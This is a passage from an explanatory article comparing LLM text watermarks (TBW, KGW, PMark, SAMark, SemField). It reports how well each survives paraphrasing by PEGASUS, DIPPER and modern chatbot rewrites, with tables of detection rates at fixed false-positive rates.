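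The comparison doesn't match the methods' false positive rates. In a separate analysis of TBW alone, the detector caught 82.6% of the base model's reviews after DIPPER at a 10% false positive rate. If the 87.6% in the table describes the same reviews, its false positive rate must be above 10%. At a 1% false positive rate, TBW caught 66.9% of the base model's reviews after DIPPER and 34.8% of the fine-tuned model's. The study doesn't report KGW's detection rates at these false positive rates.

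DIPPER's control for changing words was also set to a milder level than in the main test. This may be why KGW, which depends on pairs of neighbouring words, did better after DIPPER than after PEGASUS in all three settings.

The sample reviews hurt TBW because the generator picks a topic from the whole prompt, including the two reviews of other papers, while the detector uses the topic of the paper under review. Every prompt contained the same two samples, so the generator may have used the same wrong list for many papers.

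The detection rates before rewording fit this explanation. With sample reviews in the prompt, TBW caught 62.6% of reviews at a 1% false positive rate and only 66.9% at 10%. If the mark were merely weak, the lower threshold would have caught many more. The small gain suggests that the reviews fall into two groups, one scored against the right list with high scores and the other scored against the wrong list with very low scores. Rewording with PEGASUS lowered the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate only slightly, to 60.9%. Nemecek and colleagues suggest choosing sample reviews that match the paper's topic.

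### Newer watermarks and stronger paraphrasers

PEGASUS and DIPPER are old and weak paraphrasers by the standards of 2026, when anyone can ask a chatbot to rewrite a page. Several newer watermarks have been tested against chatbot rewriting, and most of them mark whole sentences.

*PMARK* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PMark, which has the model write 64 candidates for each sentence. An encoder places the candidates in a space of meanings with four fixed directions. For each direction in turn, a secret bit determines which half of the remaining candidates to keep, and the program picks one of the last four at random. Each sentence carries four pieces of evidence, compared with one in SemStamp. After GPT-3.5-turbo reworded text that Mistral-7B had written from web-page prompts, a simplified version of PMark detected 92.0% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 63.4%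 for SIR, 54.2% for KGW and 7.4% for SynthID-Text.

PMark's secret bits depend on a sentence's position, so a rewrite that reorders, merges or splits sentences can defeat the watermark. SAMark removes this weakness by using one target region of meaning for every sentence in a response. Huo and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite whole passages while avoiding the original words. The passages came from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model prompted with book extracts. At a 1% false positive rate, SAMark detected 88.1% of the rewritten passages, compared with 57.5% for PMark, 34.4% for KGW and 10.4% for SynthID-Text. To achieve this robustness, the model generates about 47 tokens for each one it keeps, while TBW generates each token only once.

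A second group has since retested these schemes. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, proposed a watermark that picks, from 64 candidates, the sentence that moves the overall meaning of the text furthest in a secret direction. They compared it with 12 others, using both the older paraphrasers and a full rewrite by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. For text from OPT-1.3B, these are some of the detection rates at 1% false positives:

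| Scheme | Unedited | PEGASUS | DIPPER | Qwen rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.8% | 72.4% | 35.0% | 4.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 100.0% | 53.8% | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| SIR | 98.6% | 85.8% | 58.8% | 25.0% |
| PMark | 99.4% | 76.4% | 48.6% | 13.6% |
| SAMark | 90.2% | 86.8% | 72.8% | 67.2% |
| SemField | 97.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% | 69.4% |

The Qwen rewrite damaged every scheme in the table more than DIPPER did, and it cut the detection rates of the three token-based schemes by more than half. TBW would probably also lose much of its mark to such a rewrite, since a fixed list helps only with the words the rewriter keeps.

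TBW's 53.6% detection rate after DIPPER can't be compared with the rates in this table, because results for the same scheme differ too much between studies. After DIPPER, KGW's detection rate was 12.4% in the test by Nemecek and colleagues and 35.0% in the one by Gumma and colleagues, while SIR's was 24.8% and 58.8%. The two tests used different OPT models and prompts. PMark's rate fell from above 90% in its designers' test to 13.6% in the retest, which used a stronger rewriter.

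No independent group appears to have tested TBW. The PMark, SAMark and SemField comparisons omit both TBW and Unigram, so they don't show, even indirectly, how well a fixed green list survives a rewrite by a modern chatbot.
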